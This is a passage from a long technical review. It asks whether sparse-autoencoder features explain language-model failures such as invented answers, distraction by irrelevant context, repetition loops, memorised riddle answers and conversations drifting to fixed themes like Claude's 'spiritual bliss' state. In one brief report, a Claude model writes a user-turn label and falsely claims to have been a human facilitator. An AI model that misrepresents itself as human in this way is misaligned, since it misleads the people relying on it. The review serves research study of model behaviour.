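Kazei found no single latent for inventing an answer in Qwen, and suggests that the model attempts an answer by default, even when it lacks the fact. This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's account, but both could be right about the models they describe, since developers train models to decline in different ways. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Llama's activations were also much better indicators of whether an answer would be correct than those of the other two models. Meta's training is a plausible explanation for this difference,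 but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

Ferrando and colleagues' latents came from models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so name recognition seems to develop before chat training. Chat training then leads the model to use this recognition to determine whether to decline to answer.

Contrary to Kazei, *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that individual latents correspond to particular kinds of hallucination, such as confusing two entities or shifting a number. That correspondence meets the activity standard, but the paper does not test interventions on those latents and calls them a promising direction for later work.

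### Concepts in pure noise

A more radical claim is that models impose familiar concepts on input that contains nothing to recognise. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments, each on a different model.

The first used a CLIP vision transformer, which matches images with text. The researchers gave it 1.3 million images of random noise and trained an SAE on its activations at each of 12 layers. To find out what the latents stood for, they ran 50,000 real photographs through the model and looked at the 16 that activated each latent most. They called a latent interpretable if the labels of those 16 photographs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

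Many latents passed. Those from the early layers responded to textures and patterns, while later ones responded to dogs, bookshelves, sharks or jack-o'-lanterns. To test whether a latent could also steer the model, the researchers added its direction while the model processed 32 unrelated photographs. They called the latent steerable only if the model relabelled all 32 to match it. A smaller but noticeable share met this standard, mostly in the early and middle layers.

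So SAEs trained only on responses to noise can find directions that matter for real images, but this doesn't show that the model recognized sharks in the noise. A trained vision model places similar photographs close together in activation space, so the 16 photographs that extend furthest along even a random direction might show related things. Testing random directions too would show how much the noise contributed, but Suresh and colleagues don't report such a test. It would also help to know whether the shark latent is as active on noise as on photographs of sharks.

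Suresh and colleagues also trained a second set of SAEs from different random starting points. The two sets shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the later layers. The researchers take the dip as a sign that the model explores many possible concepts in its middle layers, which they call "conceptual wandering". But two SAEs trained on the same ordinary data can also learn different latents, so without the same comparison for real photographs, the dip could come from the SAEs rather than the model.

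### Shuffled words

In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled text and counted how many latents became active in Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers. They shuffled the words individually or in blocks, so the text kept its vocabulary but lost some or all of its order. The table gives the average number of active latents in some layers.

| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word blocks | 6-word blocks | Single words |
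|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

The largest increase was 81 latents, at layer 9. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models use more concepts when the input makes less sense, especially in the middle layers. The largest proportional increase, however, was at layer 11, where the count rose by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.2 at layer 9.

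The increase may also occur because the SAE was trained on ordinary text and fits shuffled text poorly. In the earlier toy case, with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), suppose ordinary text produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can represent this as 2d₂, with one active latent. If shuffling moves the activation to (1.6, 1.2), the SAE needs two active latents, 0.7d₁ + 1.5d₂. The number of active latents doubles even though the activation is the same size and may not contain any new concept.

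A poor fit should also make the SAE reconstruct activations less accurately, but Suresh and colleagues report reconstruction accuracy only for ordinary text. Another check would be to train an SAE on shuffled text and see whether it also uses more latents on that text.

Even if the model does use more concepts, that isn't necessarily an error. Without context, "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river, so it would be reasonable for a model to represent both.

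Suresh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vision model when they shuffled small patches of photographs. The largest increase was at layer 6, where the number of active latents rose from about 966 to 1,004. That is only 4%, and the SAE's description was hardly sparse even before the shuffling, since the activations themselves have only 768 numbers. They also used the count to predict whether the model would mislabel an ordinary photograph, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

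### Invented details in summaries

The third experiment is the most relevant to language models' errors. Gemma 2B-IT, a chat model older and smaller than those in the Gemma 2 family, summarised 1,006 articles, with instructions to use only the information in each one. A second model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (unfaithful).

The researchers recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 latents in the article, then fitted a linear model to predict the summary's score from these values. On held-out articles, latents at layer 11 explained 27.1% of the variation in scores. They predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Latents at layer 18 did no better than chance.

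The researchers made this prediction from the article alone, before the model wrote anything. But almost three-quarters of the variation remains unexplained, and the latents may only show what the article is about. If Gemma makes more mistakes about football transfers than about weather reports, a latent for football would predict errors without causing them. A comparison like Kazei's would help here. Kazei found that Qwen's activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from the question alone. Suresh and colleagues report no such comparison with predictions based on the article's length, subject or wording.

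The paper does compare its method with ways of detecting hallucination from the model's output, using other question sets. Its method did better on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and slightly better on TriviaQA. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the best alternative. CoQA is the closest of the three to summarising, so that result is a reason for caution about generalising from the summaries.

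Next, the researchers set to zero the ten latents at layer 11 that contributed most to the predictions. Among the 252 articles with the worst summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This intervention directly tests the effect of removing the latents, and it changes only ten of 16,384.

Some of that fall could have happened anyway, because the researchers chose the articles for their high scores. Suppose the model writes an unfaithful summary (a score of 1) of certain articles 70% of the time and a faithful one (a score of 0) otherwise. If a researcher selects the articles whose first summary was unfaithful, the average starts at 1. A second set of summaries would average 0.7, even with nothing removed. Gemma always output the most likely next word, so running the same prompt again would have produced the same summary. But any disturbance to its activations could change a few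 words and lead to a different summary, much as a second try would.

Suresh and colleagues don't report removing ten random latents of similar strength on the same 252 articles, which would show how much of the fall came from the chosen latents. They also don't describe choosing the latents on one set of articles and removing them on another.

The paper's three corrected summaries also vary in what they fix. The original summary of a review of care for older people in Wales invented a completion date, and the new one left it out. The original summary of an article about a boy with cancer invented nothing, but HHEM-2.1 penalised it for offering only a vague moral about staying positive. The new summary described his illness and his following on social media. The fall in the average score may therefore reflect better coverage of the articles as well as fewer inventions.

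Suresh and colleagues don't say what the ten latents represent, so they give no evidence linking these latents to familiarity. They also never test their whole account in a single model. They found concepts in noise in a vision model, extra active latents in Pythia and unfaithful summaries in Gemma. To connect these findings, they could check whether more latents activate in Gemma on the articles it summarises unfaithfully.

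### One familiarity feature or several

The four standards separate these experiments fairly clearly:

| Experiment | Activity | Addition | Removal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, but only at extreme strengths | Mixed results | Partly, on new songs |
| Default refusal, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | On selected prompts | On selected prompts, often beyond zero | Not shown |
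| Refusing or inventing, Qwen3-1.7B | Yes, for refusal | Mostly changes the opening words | Opposite push only | Yes, for refusal |
| Noise images, CLIP | Yes, on real photographs | Yes, for some latents | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shuffled text, Pythia-160m | Higher counts only | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Summaries, Gemma 2B-IT | Yes | Not tested | Yes, without a random control | Yes, but weakly |

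None of the experiments shows that a familiarity feature, at its natural strength, usually causes a model to invent facts. Anthropic's account comes closest because it explains why a familiar name would lead to an invented answer, but it is based on selected cases in one model.

Models probably represent familiarity with several features. The known-name and unknown-name latents in Gemma 2 2B are in different layers and don't behave as opposites, since one strongly increases refusals while the other barely reduces them. In Gemma 2 9B, the latent that best identified unknown names had less effect on attention than the second-best one. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate latent in an older Gemma model that was active just before the answer and responded to text about undisclosed information. It distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing.

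Some of these latents seem to track whether a name is familiar, others whether the model has the fact, and others whether it is about to decline to answer. The model can invent an answer when the name is familiar but it doesn't have the fact. To test this, researchers could take wrong answers about familiar names, hold all the known-name latents at their average levels, and count how often the model now says it doesn't know.

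## Whether features explain distraction by context and repetition

A familiar-looking problem can mislead a model, just as a familiar name can. A model may answer the original version of a famous riddle when given one with a detail changed. Irrelevant text can also shift an answer. For example, reading that Japan is in Asia can make a model more likely to say that Greece is too. A model can also get stuck repeating the same paragraph. These failures need separate explanations. Researchers have linked the effect of irrelevant text to particular attention heads, and repetition to both attention heads and SAE latents.

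### Irrelevant text and longer reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that writing out reasoning before answering, as many recent models do, can make them worse at ignoring irrelevant text. They told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added one to five distractors, and asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always 2. The distractors were either statements about probabilities and other figures or snippets of Python code.

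Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning. When made to reason at length, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the numerical distractors and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same with the numbers, but with the code it started lower and improved with longer reasoning.

The researchers also let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five numerical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that reasoning causes the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. R1 didn't show this decline when the researchers set the length, but Claude Opus 4 got worse either way.

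The models' written reasoning often raised the simple answer and then returned to the distractors in an attempt to use everything in the prompt. Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on existing arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added, so the effect depends on the kind of distractor.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, irrelevant chat histories and material that only looked relevant to tasks from 11 datasets. Performance fell by as much as 80%, though typical drops were smaller. More reasoning again made the results worse. The models also paid disproportionate attention to the distracting tokens, but this finding meets only the activity standard.

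### Contextual entrainment

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a much simpler case, where they could look for the components responsible. They gave models the start of a factual sentence, such as "Greece is located on the continent of", and put irrelevant text before it. The words in that text became more likely to come next. Both "Japan is in Asia" and the word "Asia" alone raised the probability of "Asia", and even a random word such as "Promotion" became more likely when it appeared there. The researchers call this contextual entrainment, and they found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models.

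These words usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context multiplied it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" boosted "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" boosted "Asia".

Context that doesn't contain the answer can also help. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but when the prompt followed a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian, the model's top answers included "Spanish". Entrainment therefore counts as distraction only when it makes an answer worse.

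To find the attention heads behind the effect, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads a switch. Testing heads one at a time could miss those that work together, and there are far too many combinations to try. The researchers therefore gave every switch an adjustable probability of being off, and used gradient descent to find the probabilities that minimised

L = (score of distracting word − score of correct word) + λ × (expected share of heads switched off)

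The first part rewards choices of heads that put the correct word further ahead, and the second keeps the number of heads small. The search used 80% of the facts of one type, and the reported results are for facts the search had not used.

For countries and their capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows the results on the unused facts when these heads were switched off. The gap is the correct word's score minus the distracting word's score.

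| Heads | Distracting context | Average gap | Average rank of distracting word |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| On | Yes | 7.69 | 38 |
| Off | No | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| Off | Yes | 13.20 | 1,290 |

Adding the context moved the distracting word from about 1,757th place to 38th, and switching off the heads reversed most of that rise. This removal test used cases where the effect arose naturally, and its result also held for new facts of the same type.

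However, the correct capital ranked first on average in all four conditions. A gap of 7.69 makes the correct word about 2,200 times as likely as the distracting one, so for capitals the experiment measured a shift towards a wrong answer that the model would almost never give. The gap was smaller for other kinds of fact. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the average gap with a distracting context was only 0.97, which makes the correct word about 2.6 times as likely. Switching off the heads for that relation widened the gap to 11.16.

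The gap for capitals was wider with a distracting context and the heads turned off than in the unaltered model with no context. The intervention therefore did more than undo the distraction, probably because the search optimized for the widest possible gap rather than a return to normal.

Turning off the 36 heads had little effect on other abilities. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation, which the model had to work out from a few examples in the prompt, fell by at most 3 percentage points. But each type of fact had its own set of 30 to 110 heads, with some overlap, so preventing distraction this way would require knowing in advance what kind of question the user was going to ask.

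Larger models resist some kinds of entrainment better than smaller ones but are more prone to others. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in two older families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tendency to repeat a whole sentence from the prompt weakens with size in four model families. These results are compatible if larger models get better both at judging what a sentence means and at copying. A single feature for "being distracted" would be unlikely to explain both trends.

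### What a feature account would have to add

Attention heads move information between tokens, so finding the responsible heads shows the route the distraction takes but not what information they move. For the random words, there may be little more to learn, because almost any word in the vocabulary seems to become more likely after appearing in the prompt. The cause must therefore be a general copying process rather than a feature for one concept.

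One of Niu and colleagues' examples suggests that the heads can pass on more than the exact words in the prompt. They asked Llama for the capital of Nigeria after the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow". "Moscow" became the fourth most likely answer, but "Berlin", which appears nowhere in the prompt, came second. Switching off the 36 heads dropped "Berlin" to 53rd place and "Moscow" to 68th. The heads may have been passing on something like "Germany" and "capital", which later layers used to produce "Berlin".

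Researchers could test this by using an SAE to split what the 36 heads add to the residual stream into latents, and removing only the latents for Germany. If "Berlin" fell back while "Moscow" stayed the same, features would explain which concept caused which part of the distraction. If only removing the heads' whole output reduced the distraction, the heads would explain it better than features do.

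A feature account should also explain why the heads attend to the irrelevant sentence. Liu and Deng's latents that alter queries and keys might explain this.

### Induction heads and loops

Entrainment raises the probability of a word that appeared anywhere earlier in the text. Induction heads act more selectively, by continuing a sequence the model has already seen. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B when A appears again. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes this mechanism as two attention heads working together.

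Niu and colleagues illustrate this mechanism with the meaningless sequence "Category 40 ids node struction". If the text later repeats "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction". It does this in two steps, neither of which depends on what the words mean. The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "struction" holds the information that "node" came before it. When "node" appears again, the second head attends to that position and raises the score of "struction".

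This could keep a loop going once it starts. Suppose a repeated phrase begins 3 points behind the alternatives, and each earlier copy adds 1 point to its score. The chance of another copy is then 12% after one copy, 50% after three, and 88% after five. The model's own output makes further repetition more likely, much as the base64 latents described earlier keep reactivating themselves.

A model also needs induction heads to copy a name correctly or follow a pattern in examples, so an explanation of loops has to show why the model keeps copying when it should stop. Some researchers have looked for that explanation in the model's features.

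### Latents that make a model repeat itself

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for latents that cause repetition in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To decide which layers to search, they used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" over "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most.

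In the two leading layers of each model, they amplified one latent at a time to about twice its original activation and had the model answer questions. They scored each answer by the share of its words that occurred more than once, and called a latent a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4. The score also counts ordinary repetition. In its simplest form, it gives "the cat and the dog" 0.4, because two of the five words are "the".

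The researchers then turned all the repetition features in a layer up or down together. The table shows average scores on questions that ask for lists, which tend to produce repetition.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other latents amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
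| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The two kinds of amplified latent differ partly because of how they were selected, since the comparison latents came from those that had not caused repetition. Turning the features down is the better test, because the researchers hadn't chosen them for their effect when turned down. It reduced repetition on the list questions but made little difference on simple factual ones, where there was less repetition to remove. In Llama's layer 24, the score on the factual questions fell only from 0.19 to 0.17.

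The features that appeared in more than one set of questions related to names, times and mathematics, not to repetition itself. Amplifying a latent for names may simply make a model write more names, including the same one several times. Templeton and colleagues similarly found that clamping a latent too high could make Claude repeat one token forever. Yao and colleagues may therefore have found latents that can produce repetition when amplified, rather than those that start it in ordinary use.

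They also checked for harm using perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. On the list questions, turning the features down raised perplexity from 8.5 to 17.2 in Gemma and from 8.7 to 23.1 in GPT-2, but lowered it from 16.7 to 10.4 in Llama, compared with always choosing the most likely next token. A rise doesn't necessarily mean worse writing, since repetitive text is easy to predict. Still, a simpler method, picking each token at random from the most likely few, reduced repetition in Gemma almost as much, bringing the score to 0.14 compared with 0.13 for turning down the features.

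For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team collected answers in which a model had naturally begun repeating itself endlessly, and compared each latent's activity on the first and last occurrence of the same token. Using the same token made any difference more likely to reflect the repetition than the word. In Qwen3-8B, the activity of the latents they found rose sharply around the start of a loop and stayed high, but remained near zero in an answer without one. Amplifying the latents produced loops, and suppressing them on prompts that tended to cause loops reduced repetition.

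This is stronger evidence than a search for latents that can induce repetition, because it covers activity and suppression in natural cases. But a latent that merely detects repetition would also become active when a loop starts. The same report's study of models that switch into Chinese by mistake gives a clearer example of timing. The signal for the Chinese-language latent rose over the tokens before the switch, and subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made it less likely to happen.

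The latents that were active during endless loops were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when it copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. The Qwen team had expected endless loops and ordinary repetition to involve different latents. These latents seem to represent repetition in general, so they can't explain on their own why the model fails to stop. Permanently suppressing them could also damage useful copying.

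The team therefore used the latents to steer one answer in each group towards repetition during reinforcement learning, as a bad example for the model to learn to avoid. In three Qwen3 models, this reduced endless loops faster and further than ordinary reinforcement learning. Effects on other abilities were mixed. For example, Qwen3-8B gained 2.3 percentage points on a multilingual mathematics test and lost 2.1 on following instructions, compared with a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 0.6 after ordinary training. The improvement doesn't confirm that the latents caused the original loops, because repetitive answers produced another way might have worked equally well as bad examples.

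### Famous problems with a detail changed

Unlike a loop, which copies text from the model's own output, a remembered solution comes from training. Gema and colleagues tested whether models apply remembered solutions by asking trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes. One question described a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asked how many rooms there were. The models often remarked on the resemblance to the birthday paradox and then attempted a complicated solution. When the researchers set how long the models should reason, adding unrelated puzzles to the prompt tended to raise accuracy, most clearly in o3. The extra material probably made the paradox harder to recognise.

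In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, none of which used a separate reasoning mode. They altered 30 riddles so that none contained a trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
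|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Gemini's result shows that not every model has this weakness. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model recalled the rest, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. General ability can't easily explain this, because a more capable model should do better on both.

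However, a model that looks for a trick might have learned only that questions in this style usually contain one, without recalling the particular riddle. Two other studies provide more direct evidence of recall. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles and found that the models often reproduced memorised solutions that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used trivial versions of famous puzzles and reported that when o3 and R1 were wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle. When the researchers moved the same trivial problems into a different setting, every model did better, so the difficulty lay in the familiar wording.

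### How to trace a remembered answer to features

No published study appears to trace such an error to particular features, although a small one could have escaped notice. Researchers could attempt this with Qwen-Scope, which includes SAEs for every layer of seven open models. They could first check whether one of those models makes the error, then use its SAEs to look for the features involved.

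They would need matched pairs of original and altered puzzles. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) gives suitable rules for altering a puzzle: the change should be small, keep the difficulty about the same, and produce a single answer that differs from the old one. A third version should present the altered puzzle in unfamiliar wording. If the model solves that version but not the altered original, the familiar wording caused the failure.

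On half of the puzzles, the researchers would estimate how much each latent contributes to the famous answer over the correct one, which is called its attribution. The important latents should favour the famous answer on both the original and the altered puzzle, but favour it much less on the reworded one. The researchers should also repeat Ma and colleagues' insertion test with stock phrases such as "How is this possible?" to rule out latents that detect only the phrase.

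The researchers would then hold the selected latents at their average values while the model attempted the other half of the puzzles. One could measure how much of the problem the latents account for as

share explained = (altered accuracy after removal − altered accuracy before) / (reworded accuracy − altered accuracy before)

Suppose the model solves 40% of the altered puzzles and 90% of the reworded ones. If removing the latents raises accuracy on the altered puzzles to 65%, they account for half of the 50-point gap. Removing them should leave accuracy on the reworded puzzles at about 90%. It might lower accuracy on the original puzzles, which would be further evidence that the latents carry the remembered answers. Removing other latents of similar strength should have little effect.

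It would be best to start with answers given without written reasoning. If a model first writes that a question resembles the birthday paradox, that sentence becomes part of its input, and removing a latent from the prompt may not prevent the distraction.

The choice of test puzzles also matters because a model might have a separate latent for each famous puzzle. Removing latents found with the cowboy riddle would then help only on new alterations of that riddle, not on a puzzle about fishermen. If removal also helped on entirely different puzzles, the model would probably have a more general feature for problems it has seen before, similar to the latents for known names.

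## Whether features explain where long conversations settle

A familiar riddle can mislead a model within a single answer. Attraction can also build up over many replies, until conversations with quite different openings end on the same theme. This convergence is well documented, but researchers dispute whether something inside the model pulls conversations towards these themes or whether small preferences add up because each reply becomes part of the next prompt.

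### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case is in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and behaviour) that Anthropic published with Claude 4 in May 2025. Staff connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

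The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, an average of 96 times in each. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says about 100% of conversations reach the state, but the card gives 90% to 100% for the early discussions of consciousness and only "most" for the spiritual ending.

When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but had not reached the spiritual stage. The state also occurred outside idle conversation between two copies. In tests where an automated auditor gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the state within 50 turns. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases.

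Only some models reach this state. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those from models in the 4.5 generation or later. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations in exchanges of single emoji, and Mythos Preview ended 55% in circular talk about being unable to finish. All these models can presumably represent spirituality, so having a feature for it can't be the whole explanation.

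### Debates between seven models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tests whether models settle into characteristic states whatever the topic. Seven models debated 20 controversial social and policy questions for 20 turns, with one side assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The two sides were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play), and mixed play covered 16 of the 21 possible pairs.

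A small, separate network turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. The paper's "latent space" therefore represents the texts, not the debating models' activations. To remove the effect of the topic, the researchers subtracted each topic's average from the replies on that topic. They then compared the last replies, which they called endpoints.

Self-play debates started close together and moved apart, with each model's endpoints in its own region. Ko and Geiping measured the separation for a model A as

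S = (mean squared distance from A's endpoints to the nearest other model's endpoints) / (mean squared distance from A's endpoints to their own average)

The researchers treat scores above 1 as evidence of separate regions, but this score can never be below 1. If two models have identical endpoints, at −1 and 1, the top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is 1, so each model still scores 2. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The eight include Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers ran only in shorter self-play debates.

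Two checks provide better evidence. Models still separated when both sides were neutral "discussants", and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds. A language model judge scored each reply for traits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. In Anthropic's open-ended conversations, Haiku 4.5 was likewise the only model that focused mainly on the conversation itself, which it did half the time. Finding this habit in both policy debates and free conversation is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the topic.

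Mixed play shows how well a model keeps to its usual endpoint when its partner behaves differently. If A ends at s_A in self-play, B ends at s_B, and A ends at m when paired with B, the pull on A is

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

If A ends at 0 on a line and B ends at 10 in self-play, and A ends at 3 when they debate each other, the pull is 0.3. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano the highest (0.67). Endpoints in mixed pairs were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended very slightly further apart.

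Some of this pull could be an artefact. Both differences in the formula subtract the same self-play endpoint, so random variation in that endpoint tends to make them point the same way, even if B had no influence. Replacing the mixed debate with a second self-play debate would show how large this effect is. The mixed debates' endpoints also moved away from the line between the two self-play endpoints, by about 0.8 times the distance between them, so a mixed debate isn't simply a blend of the two models' habits.

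The traits give more direct evidence that a model's partner influences it. Models commented more on the conversation when paired with Claude Haiku, and flattered more when paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. A model's end state therefore depends partly on the text it receives, and any explanation based on the model's own features has to account for that.

### Other end states and paraphrase loops

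A survey posted to an online forum in early 2026 covered many more models, though informally. Its author had two copies of each model talk to each other for 30 turns, using five open-ended prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast degenerated into strings of invented words, while GPT-5.2 drifted towards designing systems and protocols. When asked to talk about climbing, GPT-5.2 stayed on the subject but ended up analysing failures as if climbing were an engineering problem. An explicit instruction not to build systems only delayed this, and GPT-5.2 had produced a full decision procedure by turn 22.

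Readers raised two doubts. First, all five prompts invited free exploration, which might encourage a spiritual or excessively positive tone. Second, in one conversation Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the label that marks a user's turn in Anthropic's chat format, then claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. A commenter suggested that the model was just writing the next part of the transcript. The climbing test partly addresses the first doubt for GPT-5.2, but the second means that some apparent end states may come from how researchers connect the models.

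The survey also compared versions of OLMo from different points in its training. Midway through supervised fine-tuning, every conversation ended up alternating between two passages, repeated word for word. After preference training the conversations became varied, and late in reinforcement learning most ended in short, meditative phrases. This is weak evidence, since there were only five conversations per version, but it suggests that training can change where conversations settle.

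Loops of two also occur without any conversation. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models kept returning to a few of the enormous number of possible wordings. Ko and Geiping describe the usual pattern as a cycle of two, in which version A leads to B and B leads back to A. Alternating between prompts or models disrupted the cycles only slightly.

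A cycle of two makes sense for this task because a paraphrase has to differ from its input. If B is the most likely rewording of A, and A is the most likely rewording of B, the model will alternate between them. This cycle is an attractor in the mathematical sense, but it involves no preferred theme.

### How a slight bias can compound

The essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) suggests that the spiritual conversations come from a small bias that accumulates. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture over and over, small distortions in one direction added up until the people in it were caricatures. Similarly, a slight tendency to bring up consciousness would be invisible in a reply about flatworm genetics but would build up when two copies of Claude respond to each other. The essay traces this tendency to Claude's character, because Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate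 and curious, and people with those traits in its training text may often talk about spirituality. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovac and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern that biases too small to matter in one output can grow as text passes from model to model.

Suppose a theme has a 1% chance of appearing in the first reply, and each turn multiplies its odds by a constant r. After n turns the odds are

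(0.01 / 0.99) × rⁿ

With r = 1.3 and n = 20, the odds are 0.0101 × 190 = 1.92, which is a probability of 66%.

| Turns | r = 1.1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 7 | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 6% | 66% |
| 30 | 15% | 96% |

The calculation requires only a small bias in the model and a transcript that carries it forward, not a strong internal attractor. The goblin feedback loop worked similarly, except that it ran through training data. The table also shows how models with slightly different biases could settle on very different themes, which might explain why spiritual bliss disappeared between generations of Claude. Anthropic found that conversations that stop after seven turns rarely reach the theme, which is consistent with amplification but also with any other gradual process.

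Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that a conversation can escalate without the partner joining in. Testers sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over. After about seven turns, the model typically began a story or a series of fun facts. These grew more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns and eventually shrank to emoji or "hi". Since the user's message never changed, the escalation must have come from the model's own earlier replies or from the growing number of greetings.

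Ko and Geiping's results on opinions are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the account, in which every small bias compounds without limit. They had each model rate its own position on a scale of 1 to 5 after every turn. Copies without an assigned side settled at levels characteristic of the model, with Grok 4.1 more supportive and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, rather than becoming steadily more extreme. A fuller account would have to identify which tendencies reinforce themselves and where they stop growing.

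Amplification also doesn't explain the bias itself. An internal feature could make r equal to 1.3, and the transcript could then amplify that bias. The next question is whether any known feature changes in the right way as conversations go on.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

The closest candidate is a direction described by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They instructed three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each role, they collected up to 1,200 answers, discarded those that didn't fit the role, and averaged the middle-layer activations over the remaining answers. They did the same for answers in the model's ordinary manner, then calculated

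axis = (average for the ordinary assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

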